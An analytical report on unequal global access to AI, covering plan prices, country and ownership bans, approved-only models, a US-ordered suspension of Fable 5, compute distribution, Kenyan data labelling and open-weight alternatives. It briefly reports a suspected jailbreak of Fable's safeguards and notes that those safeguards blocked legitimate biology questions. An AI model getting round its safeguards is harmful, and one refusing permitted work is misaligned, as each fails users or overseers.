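Pro subscribers have to buy credits on top of their $20 monthly subscription to use Fable, so regular use of Anthropic's strongest public model effectively starts at $100 a month. How much they miss without Fable depends on the work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable scored higher on one measure and Opus on the other. Anthropic recommends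 Opus for most everyday coding and office work.

Cheaper plans also catch up quickly. Opus 5.5 scores higher than Fable 5.1, the previous flagship, on nearly every test in Anthropic's table. Pro subscribers are behind the frontier, consistent with the stratification thesis, but probably by months rather than years.

Usage limits restrict people's use of AI in a way that never applied to computers they owned. How quickly users reach these limits depends on the model, the length of their conversations, the size of their files and the language they use, since the same text takes more tokens in Khmer than in English.

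### Can people afford it?

The UN Broadband Commission, a group of UN agencies, governments and companies, set a target for entry-level broadband in low- and middle-income countries to cost less than 2% of monthly national income per person by 2025. By that standard, a $20 monthly AI subscription is affordable where annual national income is more than $12,000 per person. A $100 subscription is affordable only above $60,000, a level few countries exceed.

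The next table gives each plan's price as a share of monthly income per person. The figures for Spain and Jordan use GDP per person from Misra and colleagues' data, and the last row uses roughly the income level below which the World Bank classes a country as low-income.

| Annual income per person | $20 plan | $100 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (close to the United States) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
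| $33,500 (Spain) | 0.7% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| $4,500 (Jordan) | 5.3% | 27% | 53% |
| $1,100 (top of the low-income group) | 22% | 109% | 218% |

An average Jordanian would spend a larger share of income on the $20 plan than an average American would on the $200 plan. Most people earn less than the average because a few high incomes pull it up. They also have to pay for an internet connection before they can pay for AI.

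These figures assume that providers charge the American price everywhere, although some offer cheaper plans in poorer countries. The comparison with broadband is also harsh, because the Broadband Commission's target covers only a basic connection. The closest equivalent to that is the free plan, which includes Sonnet, web search, voice conversations and file creation. Price therefore does little to stop someone with a phone and a connection from using AI occasionally, but it can prevent them from using it heavily or accessing the best models.

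The form of payment can be an obstacle too. On its website, Anthropic accepts credit cards for individual plans but not bank transfers or invoices, although a phone's app store may offer other ways to pay. *Choosing a Claude plan* lists Pro at $200 a year, which saves $40 compared with paying monthly but requires the full amount at once.

### Restrictions by country and owner

Providers refuse to serve people in some countries, even if they can pay. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and as of 2025 neither list included mainland China, Russia or Iran.

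In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access, though locally owned firms there could keep it. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel Chinese-controlled companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services.

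Household surveys don't usually cover whether people have a provider's permission to use its product, because people didn't need a manufacturer's approval to use a computer. A survey could record that a Russian engineer uses AI without showing that the leading American companies won't sell to her.

People can sometimes get around a national restriction by routing their traffic through another country, as some Claude users probably do through the Seychelles. Others can use a domestic product, as many people in China did after DeepSeek released its free chatbot. Exclusion would matter more for a country with no strong AI developer of its own, although people there can also run foreign open-weight models.

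### Models for approved users only

Providers also restrict their most dangerous models, or the most dangerous uses of them, to approved organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic considered existing safeguards too weak for a wider release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a public version followed less than three months later.

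That version was Fable 5, released on June 9 alongside Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the two are identical except that Fable limits what users can do. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the current versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology let the company offer Fable to "all users", but people on the free plan don't get it. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

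When Fable's safeguards flag a question, an older model usually answers instead. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. A subscriber may therefore get the frontier model for an essay about the French Revolution but an older one for an essay about viruses.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ very little outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research with AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Within those subjects, approved organisations have capabilities that nobody else can buy. A security team at a Zambian bank would pay the same price per token as an American one, but it would still need Anthropic's approval. Large, well-known organisations probably find it easier to show that their work is legitimate. Approval rates by country and size of organisation would show whether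 the process favours them.

Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to detect misuse, which may matter more to some users than the price. Some eligible business customers can avoid this, and Anthropic is developing a system that would run the checks on the customer's own infrastructure. A lawyer with a personal subscription would have to accept the 30 days or choose another model.

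There are good reasons to restrict a model like Mythos, since a tool that helps a bank find flaws in its software can also help a criminal find them first. If the companies that maintain browsers and operating systems get the tool early, they can fix flaws before attackers know about them, which protects millions of people who never use the model. Anthropic could also make a hospital in Jordan safer by refusing access to someone who would attack it.

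But the group with early access will mainly look for flaws in its own software. If all its members are large American companies, software that only Jordanian hospitals use will remain unchecked while attackers' tools improve. Safeguards can also block harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and it later changed the biology safeguards to block fewer legitimate questions.

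Developers use their new models before anyone else. OpenAI's researchers ran experiments on its Astra models in July and August 2026, while the company was still tightening their security. Mink argues in *The Rundown AI* that early access gives the leading companies time to work out how to use a new model in their research, and that large budgets then let them use it at scale. The advantage would compound if better research produced the next model sooner. If the delay before public release stays at a few months, though, competitors could adopt the same methods soon afterwards.

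### Three weeks without Fable

Fable 5 is also the clearest case of a provider withdrawing access. Subscribers were supposed to be able to use it without spending credits for an introductory period of about two weeks, until June 22 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*), but they had access for only three days.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not verify users' nationality in real time, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026).

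Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the risk, but it had also warned at launch that no safeguards were perfect.

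The Department of Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quotes. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates Fable's return to July 1. By then, a group of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate government approval.

The shutdown applied to Americans as well as foreigners only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If providers introduce such checks, they could apply the next order to foreigners alone. A German company that had built its products around the model would then lose access while its American competitors kept it.

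An event like this would barely show up in statistics on AI use, because Anthropic's other models remained available and a customer who switched from Fable to Opus would count as an AI user throughout.

Providers also change what they offer without a government order. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o, which many people preferred. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so people on the free plan had less choice than before.

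Smaller changes can be hard to evaluate. Anthropic used to sell "Max 20x" for $200 a month. The same price now buys Ultra, which allows ten times Pro's weekly use and has no five-hour limit for verified accounts. The "20x" and the "ten times" may refer to different limits, so even a subscriber could struggle to tell whether the service got better or worse. Anthropic states that it can change its prices and plans at its discretion.

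### Use without a ceiling

The normalisation thesis relies on the share of people online being capped at 100%. Depth of use has no such cap, because someone who already uses AI every day can run more agents, for longer, on more expensive models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) values the tokens used by the company's researchers at the prices it charges outside customers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), puts the median for October at $2,400.

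| Period in 2026 | Median researcher's daily use at list prices |
|---|---|
| Late March | $14 |
| Mid-August | Over $600 |
| October | $2,400 |

Both increases amount to roughly one doubling a month, the same rate Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* also reports growth in token use, with the research department's median 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

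At 21 working days a month, $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000, or some 2,500 times the price of a $20 subscription. The difference in usage may be much smaller. The $50,000 is what an outside customer would have paid at list prices (OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower), while the $20 is a flat fee for use up to a limit. A customer who regularly reaches that limit may receive tokens worth much more than $20 at list prices. Anthropic's $100 plan, for example, includes $100 of API credits each month on top of the ordinary allowance. If a fully used $20 plan provided $200 worth of tokens, the researcher would be using about 250 times as much as the subscriber.

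Even the smaller ratio is far larger than any difference in the share of people who use AI. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme group, since their job is to improve the product their employer makes, but milder differences also appear among ordinary companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares leading customers, which it calls "frontier firms", with typical ones. Among people who use OpenAI's products each week, 21% at frontier firms and 9% at typical firms use plugins, which equip an agent for a particular kind of work and can connect it to the company's data. At OpenAI, the share is 95%. A survey of whether people use AI at work would not show these differences.

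A delay in adoption has different consequences when use has no ceiling. Suppose that use per person doubles every *d* months in one group and that a second group follows the same path *L* months later. As long as the growth continues:

leading group's use ÷ lagging group's use = 2^(*L*/*d*)

If AI use doubles every month, a group with a six-month lead uses 64 times as much AI as the group behind it. If use doubles every year, the leading group uses 1.4 times as much. The ratio stays the same while this growth lasts, but the absolute gap keeps widening. If growth instead follows an S-curve, the gap eventually shrinks toward zero because both groups approach 100% adoption.

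A poor country could get every new model within months and still fall further behind in how much it uses them, a pattern Comin and Mestieri found with older technologies.

Monthly doubling can't last long. Another 12 doublings would have the median OpenAI researcher using almost $10 million of AI a day. Budgets and the supply of compute will limit depth of use, but these limits are higher for rich users and can keep rising. Human attention also limits depth of use. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so a researcher can supervise only so many agents. That limit will weaken if agents come to need less help.

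The gap in benefits may also be much smaller than the gap in use. If each doubling of use brought the same additional benefit, increasing spending from $20 to $40 a month would help as much as increasing it from $25,000 to $50,000. The first few dollars would then matter most, and cheap plans would provide much of the benefit. OpenAI expects overall research progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments suggests. But in competition, even a small lead can decide the outcome, such as which of two software companies gets a customer. Nobody can yet say how benefits vary with depth of use across countries, because the broadest international data cover the number of users rather than how much they use AI.

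### Closing a gap overnight

A provider can extend access immediately, just as it can withdraw it. Governments that wanted to give every household a computer had to buy, deliver and repair the machines. An AI provider can upgrade millions of accounts without sending anyone a device, provided it has enough compute to serve them.

The largest such offers so far have been in India. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, to everyone in India who signed up during a promotional period. The plan had cost 399 rupees, or about $4.50, a month. Around the same time, the mobile operator Reliance Jio offered 18 months of Google's paid AI subscription at no extra charge to customers on certain 5G plans.

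Microsoft estimates that India's usage share grew by 24% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 18% across the Global South. This is consistent with the offers bringing in new users, but it is weak evidence. The period began months before the offers did, and Microsoft's estimates are less reliable in countries like India, where most people go online by phone. Chatbots already had free versions, so the offers probably affected how much people used AI more than whether they used it. Data on messages per user before and after the offers would be a better test.

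The effect may not last either. For people who accepted OpenAI's offer in November 2025, the free year was due to end in November 2026. Companies presumably expect some of these users to start paying. Those who can't afford to will go back to the free plan, though they may keep some of the skills they have gained. An offer to 5G customers also leaves out people with older phones or no 5G signal, who are likely to be poorer.

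Lower prices may expand access more than promotions in the long run. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, 20% less than for Fable 5.1. OpenAI argues that automated research could further reduce the cost of advanced AI and benefit people worldwide. If so, its researchers' heavy use of AI would eventually help people with much smaller budgets. But cheaper tokens also let rich users run more agents for the same money, so falling prices can raise everyone's use without reducing the ratio between rich and poor users.

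### How much of this is new?

Defenders of the older research can reply that van Dijk already treated access as a continuing expense and expected better-placed groups to move to newer, more expensive versions. A person who can afford a Pro subscription while her colleague has Ultra fits his theory well.

In 2016 the communication scholar Martin Hilbert compared 172 countries by installed bandwidth instead of the number of subscriptions. Bandwidth has no natural maximum, and he found that gaps reopened when faster connections arrived in richer countries first. Depth of AI use presents the same problem, which suggests measuring tokens or computing power per person alongside the share of people who use AI.

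The comparison with bandwidth has a limit. A household that can already stream films on every screen gains little from a connection ten times faster, but a company that can give AI agents ten times as much work may gain a lot if it has enough useful work and people to check the results.

The older research is less useful for understanding suppliers' decisions, which van Dijk's theory largely leaves out. The theory would not predict that a company could be refused as a customer because its owners are in another country, or that a US government order could cut off users worldwide from a model within hours.

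### Could universal-service rules work for AI?

Telephone regulators faced a similar situation, in which private companies supplied a service that almost everyone needed. In the United States, telecommunications companies pay a share of certain revenues into a universal-service fund. The fund supports networks in rural areas that are expensive to serve, takes up to $9.25 off the monthly bills of most eligible low-income households, and gives schools and libraries discounts of 20% to 90% on their connections. Companies also generally need the regulator's permission to discontinue a telephone service.

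The subsidies would be the easiest part to copy in a rich country. A $9.25 discount would cover almost half of a $20 AI plan, and schools and libraries could provide stronger models to people who can't pay for their own. Money would not be enough for everyone, since many people who don't use AI say they don't need it.

Regulators would have to decide what counts as basic service, and would have to update the definition more often than they did for telephones, because a good AI model can be outdated within a year while a telephone line stayed much the same for decades. American law offers a partial solution by defining universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services", which the regulator revises from time to time. For AI, a regulator could set the minimum relative to the frontier, for example as a model no more than a year behind the best public one. This might cost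 little, because cheaper models have been catching up quickly. To address differences in depth of use, the minimum would also have to include a guaranteed amount of use.

A duty to serve everyone would fit AI providers less well than telephone companies, which carry calls without judging what the callers discuss. An AI provider that had to answer every question for every customer could not keep Mythos away from criminals. Regulators could instead require providers to publish their criteria for access to restricted models, give reasons when they refuse an applicant and allow an independent appeal. This would keep the safeguards in place while helping legitimate users with little influence, such as a small security firm in a poor country.

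Rules against sudden disconnection, such as a requirement that providers give several months' notice before retiring a model, could help businesses that depend on it. They would not have prevented the loss of Fable 5, because the government ordered it. Anthropic responded to the order by calling for a legal process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could protect customers from arbitrary decisions, but it would have to allow for emergencies.

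Funding is the hardest part of universal service to copy for AI, because the money would have to cross borders. Universal service worked largely because a national regulator could collect money on behalf of the country's poorer or more remote customers. A Zambian regulator cannot charge Anthropic's American customers, and a levy on the company's sales in Zambia would raise little. In a country with an annual income of $1,100 per person, $20-a-month subscriptions for half the population would cost about 11% of national income. Such a country could afford shared access in clinics and schools much sooner than a subscription for every adult, unless richer countries or the providers paid most of the cost.

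## Ownership of models and computing power

Microsoft estimates that the United Arab Emirates has the world's highest rate of AI use, and Norway is also among the leaders. Yet in October 2023, none of six leading cloud companies had a site in either country where customers could rent the main Nvidia chips used for AI.

A country can have millions of AI users but own none of the models and have no influence over their development, data or prices. As AI does more of the country's office work, a growing share of what customers pay for that work can go to foreign companies. According to Microsoft, only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 in 2025: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel.

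### Where the computing power is

*人工智能计算主权* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides control over AI compute into three levels: how much of the compute is on a country's territory, which companies own the data centres, and which companies supply the chips.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was the first map of where cloud companies' AI chips are located. In October 2023, the researchers went through the websites of three American and three Chinese cloud companies and listed 187 "cloud regions", each a cluster of connected data centres. Only 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered Nvidia's AI chips. The United States, China and 15 other countries had chips suited to training new models. Another 13 countries, which the researchers call the "Compute South", had only older chips, better suited to running finished models. The remaining countries,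 the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips from these companies.

The location of a data centre matters partly because a voice assistant responds more slowly when the data centre is far away. Hosting one also gives a government legal power. A country that hosts training chips could require an audit before anyone trains a model on them, while a country in the Compute Desert has no such chips to regulate.

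Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. New chips may simply reach the American market first, in which case the gap should shrink as they spread. Or cloud companies may save money by training models in a few huge centres that serve customers everywhere, in which case the gap will last. The two explanations resemble the normalisation and stratification theses.

A later census covered nine companies, including three European ones, and found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The number of countries with chips suited to training had risen from 17 to 24. But in South America only Brazil still had AI chips, whereas the first census had also found old ones in Argentina, Chile and Peru. In Africa, only South Africa had any.

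Estimates of the concentration of computing power depend heavily on what researchers count. The table adds figures from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips (Hawkins and colleagues) | 20% | 17% |
| Capacity of co-location data centres (World Bank) | Nearly 40% | 7% |
| Capacity of the top 500 supercomputers (World Bank) | About 50% | 2% |
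| Data-centre capacity (Microsoft) | 86% for both countries together | |

The census counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. People in the industry told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that American regions probably have more chips of any given type, so 20% underestimates the American share of AI compute. The co-location measure covers centres that rent space to many companies, so it leaves out most of what the technology giants build for themselves. The supercomputer figure probably understates China's capacity, as the World Bank acknowledges. Microsoft's figure is the broadest, but it covers data centres in general rather than AI chips.

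All the measures put the poorest countries near zero. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people and less than 0.1% of co-location capacity.

### Who operates it and who gets paid

A data centre in one country may still be under another government's power. The Cloud Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold in any country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Chinese companies' projects accounted for 5% of the value, and host-country companies' projects for 11%.

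Projects with no identified operator account for 36% of the value. Among the rest, the American share was about three quarters. The data come from public announcements up to 2024, which contain little information about China, so the true American share could be lower.

Revenue is concentrated too. The World Bank estimates that the United States provided 87% of the world's cloud-computing exports between 2016 and 2021. Europe's largest cloud company, OVHcloud, had revenue of about $1 billion in 2024, compared with $117 billion for Amazon's cloud business. A country that builds its own data centre still pays foreign companies for chips, since Nvidia had 92% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in 2023.

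In 2023 lower-middle-income countries bought only 2% of American cloud exports, and low-income countries bought almost none. For now, their problem is using too little foreign computing rather than paying too much for it.

Economists also reply that a country can gain a lot from a service it imports. Suppose a Kenyan accounting firm pays a bookkeeper $80 to keep a shop's books. With AI, it needs only $40 of her labour and $10 of tokens from an American provider, so the firm or its customers save $30. If she spends the freed time on other work worth $40, Kenya is $30 better off, even though $10 has left the country. If she finds no other work, she loses $40 and Kenya is $10 worse off.

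AI's effect on national income therefore depends mainly on what people do with the time it saves, and less on who owns the models and computing power. Ownership matters more if the provider can later raise its price. Once the firm has lost the staff who could do the work without AI, the provider could charge up to $40 for the tokens before it became cheaper to rehire them.

### Adverse digital incorporation

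Research on the digital divide mostly compares people who have a technology, or use it well, with people who don't. Heeks (2022), in *Digital inequality beyond the digital divide*, argues that this leaves out people who are included in digital systems but lose because of the terms of their inclusion. He calls this "adverse digital incorporation", in which a stronger group draws a disproportionate share of the value from a weaker group's work or resources through a digital system that both belong to. The idea comes from research on poverty, where economists had found that bringing poor people into markets did not always reduce inequality.

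He describes several ways in which this happens. The last column adds a possible AI equivalent.

| Pattern | Heeks's example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | South African gig workers who earn less than the minimum wage | Poorly paid people who label training data |
| Cost-shifting | Poor women who bought phones on credit to sell calls in a crowded market | Freelancers who pay for AI tools before they have customers |
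| Legibility (making people easier to monitor) | Chinese factory managers who read workers' phone messages | Employers who monitor staff through an AI assistant |
| Enclosure | An Ecuadorian community's knowledge of medicinal plants, moved into a closed American database | A minority language's texts, used to train a commercial model |

Some systems give a stronger group more of the value. People join them because they don't know the risks, are forced to, or have no better option. The stronger group gets more because it designs the system, has more money and knowledge, benefits from the rules, or can replace the other side more easily.

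Heeks accepts that some people in the weaker group may be better off inside the system than outside it. A gig worker, for example, may earn more than she would without the platform and still get a poor share of what her work is worth. But he gives no way to calculate a fair share, so critics could apply the label to almost any profitable service. He also built the model from published examples of inequality, so those examples can't be used to test it.

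### Data labelling in Kenya

AI companies need people to label data, which includes tagging images, checking text and rating models' answers. Many of these companies hire workers in Kenya through contractors to do this.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers. They were 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the previous month, men had earned about $200 and women about $170 from their main platform or employer. Adjusted for hours, most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living and work expenses. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. The sample was small, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer because the survey was voluntary and a labour association helped run it during mass layoffs.

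Chinese AI companies paid Kenyans as little as $5.42 for shifts of up to 12 hours, or about 45 cents an hour, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*.

The first two levels of the digital divide would class these workers as advantaged, since they are online, well educated and experienced with AI. Researchers could record their exhaustion and low pay under the third level, which includes harms, but that level gives no reason to expect these harms among such skilled people. Heeks's theory does give a reason, which is that the workers have few other jobs to choose from, while their clients can easily replace them.

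The contractor Sama shows how much the client's decisions matter. Sama has said that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, but *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) questions this claim. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates working conditions, listed changes Sama had made. But in April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The workers were no less skilled than before, but neither their skills nor better conditions at Sama could protect them from its client's decision.

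The two approaches also suggest different remedies. Someone focused on skills might train more Kenyans to label data, but Heeks's theory suggests that this would do little for pay because each worker would become easier to replace. WageIndicator reports that work became harder to find as more people entered the market. Ordinary supply and demand would also predict this, so the finding only weakly supports the theory.

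A clearer test would be whether pay rises when workers gain bargaining power but no new skills. After the labour association campaigned for two years, the contractor CloudFactory began offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects. This is a small improvement, and the campaign may not have caused it. Kenya has no law on data labelling (AFP, 2025), so if it passes one, researchers could compare pay and employment before and after the law takes effect.

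More legal pressure could also cost workers their jobs. Sama blamed lawsuits when it told creditors that it was closing down, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). This is the company's own explanation, and losing Meta's business had already hurt it. Still, the case fits Heeks's point that exclusion and bad terms are connected, because workers with no other employer to go to can be harmed both by bad terms and by losing their jobs.

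### Can open-weight models reduce dependence?

In The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan argues that relying on a supplier becomes dangerous when switching to another would be slow, expensive or very disruptive. Open-weight models make suppliers easier to replace because several hosting companies can offer the same model. A government order switched off Fable 5, but no order can switch off every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

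Open-weight models often perform worse than closed ones. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. The table gives percentage scores that Amazon (2026) published for Ergo, two closed American models and two other open-weight models, Kimi from China and Mistral Large 4 from France.

| Test | Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 |
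|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 71.3 | 71.2 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 |
| Amazon's private work tasks | 85.3 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 61.2 | 67.9 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 |

On the public coding test, Kimi and Ergo beat both closed models. On tasks that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training, they trail the closed models by 15 to 27 points. Developers may have tuned open-weight models to the kinds of problem in public tests, or Amazon's tasks may favour other strengths. Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on Amazon's tasks, which suggests that the best open-weight models are less than a generation behind for this kind of work. They are further behind in science.

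Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 on the private tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Whether it is the better choice depends on the cost of fixing its failures. If Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo 10 cents, Ergo saves 90 cents per task, but that saving could be lost if Ergo fails more often and a person has to spend half an hour on each failure.

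| Engineer's hourly pay | Cost per task with Opus 5.5 | Cost per task with Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $5.41 | $10.48 |
| $6 | $1.44 | $1.14 |

In this example, a company with high wages saves money by using the more expensive model, while one with low wages saves money with Ergo. Weaker open-weight models can therefore make economic sense in poorer countries, but staff at companies that choose them for this reason will spend more time on repairs.

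### What it takes to run a large model

A trillion-parameter model such as Mistral Large 4 takes up about 500 gigabytes if each parameter uses four bits, and about 2,000 at sixteen bits. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its smallest version is 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips have just under 200 gigabytes of memory each and cost $30,000 to $40,000, according to the World Bank. Four of them could hold the smallest version of Ergo, but companies usually buy them in servers of eight, so the chips would cost $240,000 to $320,000. Ergo may also be harder to run on Nvidia's chips than on Amazon's own, for which Amazon optimised it, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

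Amazon also hosts Ergo for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. If a server's chips cost $280,000 and last four years, the same money would buy about 23 billion output tokens a year from Amazon, enough for some 90 million ten-sentence replies in English. Including input tokens would lower the number of replies, while including the owner's spending on electricity, staff and other equipment would raise it. A national health service might need that much, but a single hospital would probably save money by renting. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) reports that businesses accept the higher cost of running the model themselves to keep their data private.

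Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. According to The Straits Times, American limits on chip exports gave them a reason to make their models efficient and cheap. Low prices suit poorer countries, and DeepSeek's free chatbot is already unusually popular in Africa. Chinese companies also operate data centres in Zambia, Ghana and Senegal, according to Richardson and colleagues.

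Users who download a Chinese model can avoid sending their data abroad, but they can't easily remove political censorship or other biases that the developer has trained into it. They also depend on the developer for the next version, which it may decide not to release. A hospital could keep using the old model indefinitely, but that model would become increasingly outdated compared with newer ones. Ergo has a similar drawback, since Amazon wrote its licence and can choose different terms for the model's successor.

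### Should countries build, share or buy?

Governments that want more control over AI can build their own data centres, share them with other countries or help people buy computing power from existing companies.

| Approach | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nationally | Two British supercomputers for AI research | £300 million | Chips may stand idle |
| Build for a region | Five African data centres planned by the businessman Strive Masiyiwa | $500 million | Most users still depend on another country |
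| Buy from cloud companies | South Korea's vouchers for start-ups | Up to $33,000 each | The state has to keep paying |

The $500 million figure for Masiyiwa's project comes from TechRepublic's *Global Divide*, which predicts that the project will meet only a fraction of African demand. The other two figures come from the World Bank. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $104 billion on AI data centres in 2024, about 200 times the cost of the African project. At the full Korean rate, $500 million would pay for vouchers for about 15,000 start-ups.

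The case for sharing AI chips between countries depends on how much of the time the chips are used. A $35,000 chip that runs constantly for four years costs about $1 an hour, before electricity. If a small country's universities and companies need it only a fifth of the time, each hour of use costs $5. Countries that share a computing centre can use the chips when the others don't need them. Several governments share the European supercomputer LUMI, in Finland, and jointly paid for its nearly 12,000 AI chips.

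A country that shares a data centre has to trust the host country. Estonia found a partial solution in 2017, when it put backup copies of important government data in Luxembourg. Estonia owns the machines, and Luxembourg treats the site like an embassy.

Large cloud companies also sell "sovereign" services that keep data inside a customer's country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase local control over data and computing, but often only change how the customer depends on the seller. If Microsoft runs a sovereign cloud in Germany, for example, the data stay in Germany but the operator is still an American company.

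Stricter ownership rules would address this. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that 25 European cloud executives asked for such rules in March 2026. Their companies would benefit, but European customers could end up with fewer suppliers and higher prices while good chips are scarce.

Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries use several foreign suppliers and make sure they can switch between them. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* adds that countries should share a small amount of computing power as a fallback, because a government with no alternative has little influence over its suppliers.

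The fallback is probably affordable if it only has to run models, not train them. A hundred servers able to run Ergo would contain about $28 million of chips, a small fraction of the cost of Masiyiwa's project. They could keep hospitals and government offices working during a dispute, with a model somewhat weaker than the usual one. They would give a country no influence over how the next model is trained, and the chips would still come from a foreign company.

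### International proposals for shared access

China and the United Nations both offered help to poorer countries in 2026. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, China promoted a package for the Global South centred on training and infrastructure, while seeking more influence over international AI rules (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Speakers from developing countries were more concerned with getting the technology than with restricting it. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy.

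UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in February for a global fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, with a target of $3 billion. That is six times the cost of Masiyiwa's project but about $4 for each person in the low-income countries. The fund would provide much more access by paying for hosted models, vouchers and small fallback centres than by building a national data centre in every country.

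The UN fund would depend on donors, while China has companies ready to supply the equipment, so Chinese help could arrive sooner. But it could tie recipients to Chinese suppliers. A government that accepts a data centre could reduce this risk by insisting on the right to run other companies' models there and to move its data elsewhere. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers makes such terms easier to get, especially before the government signs the contract.
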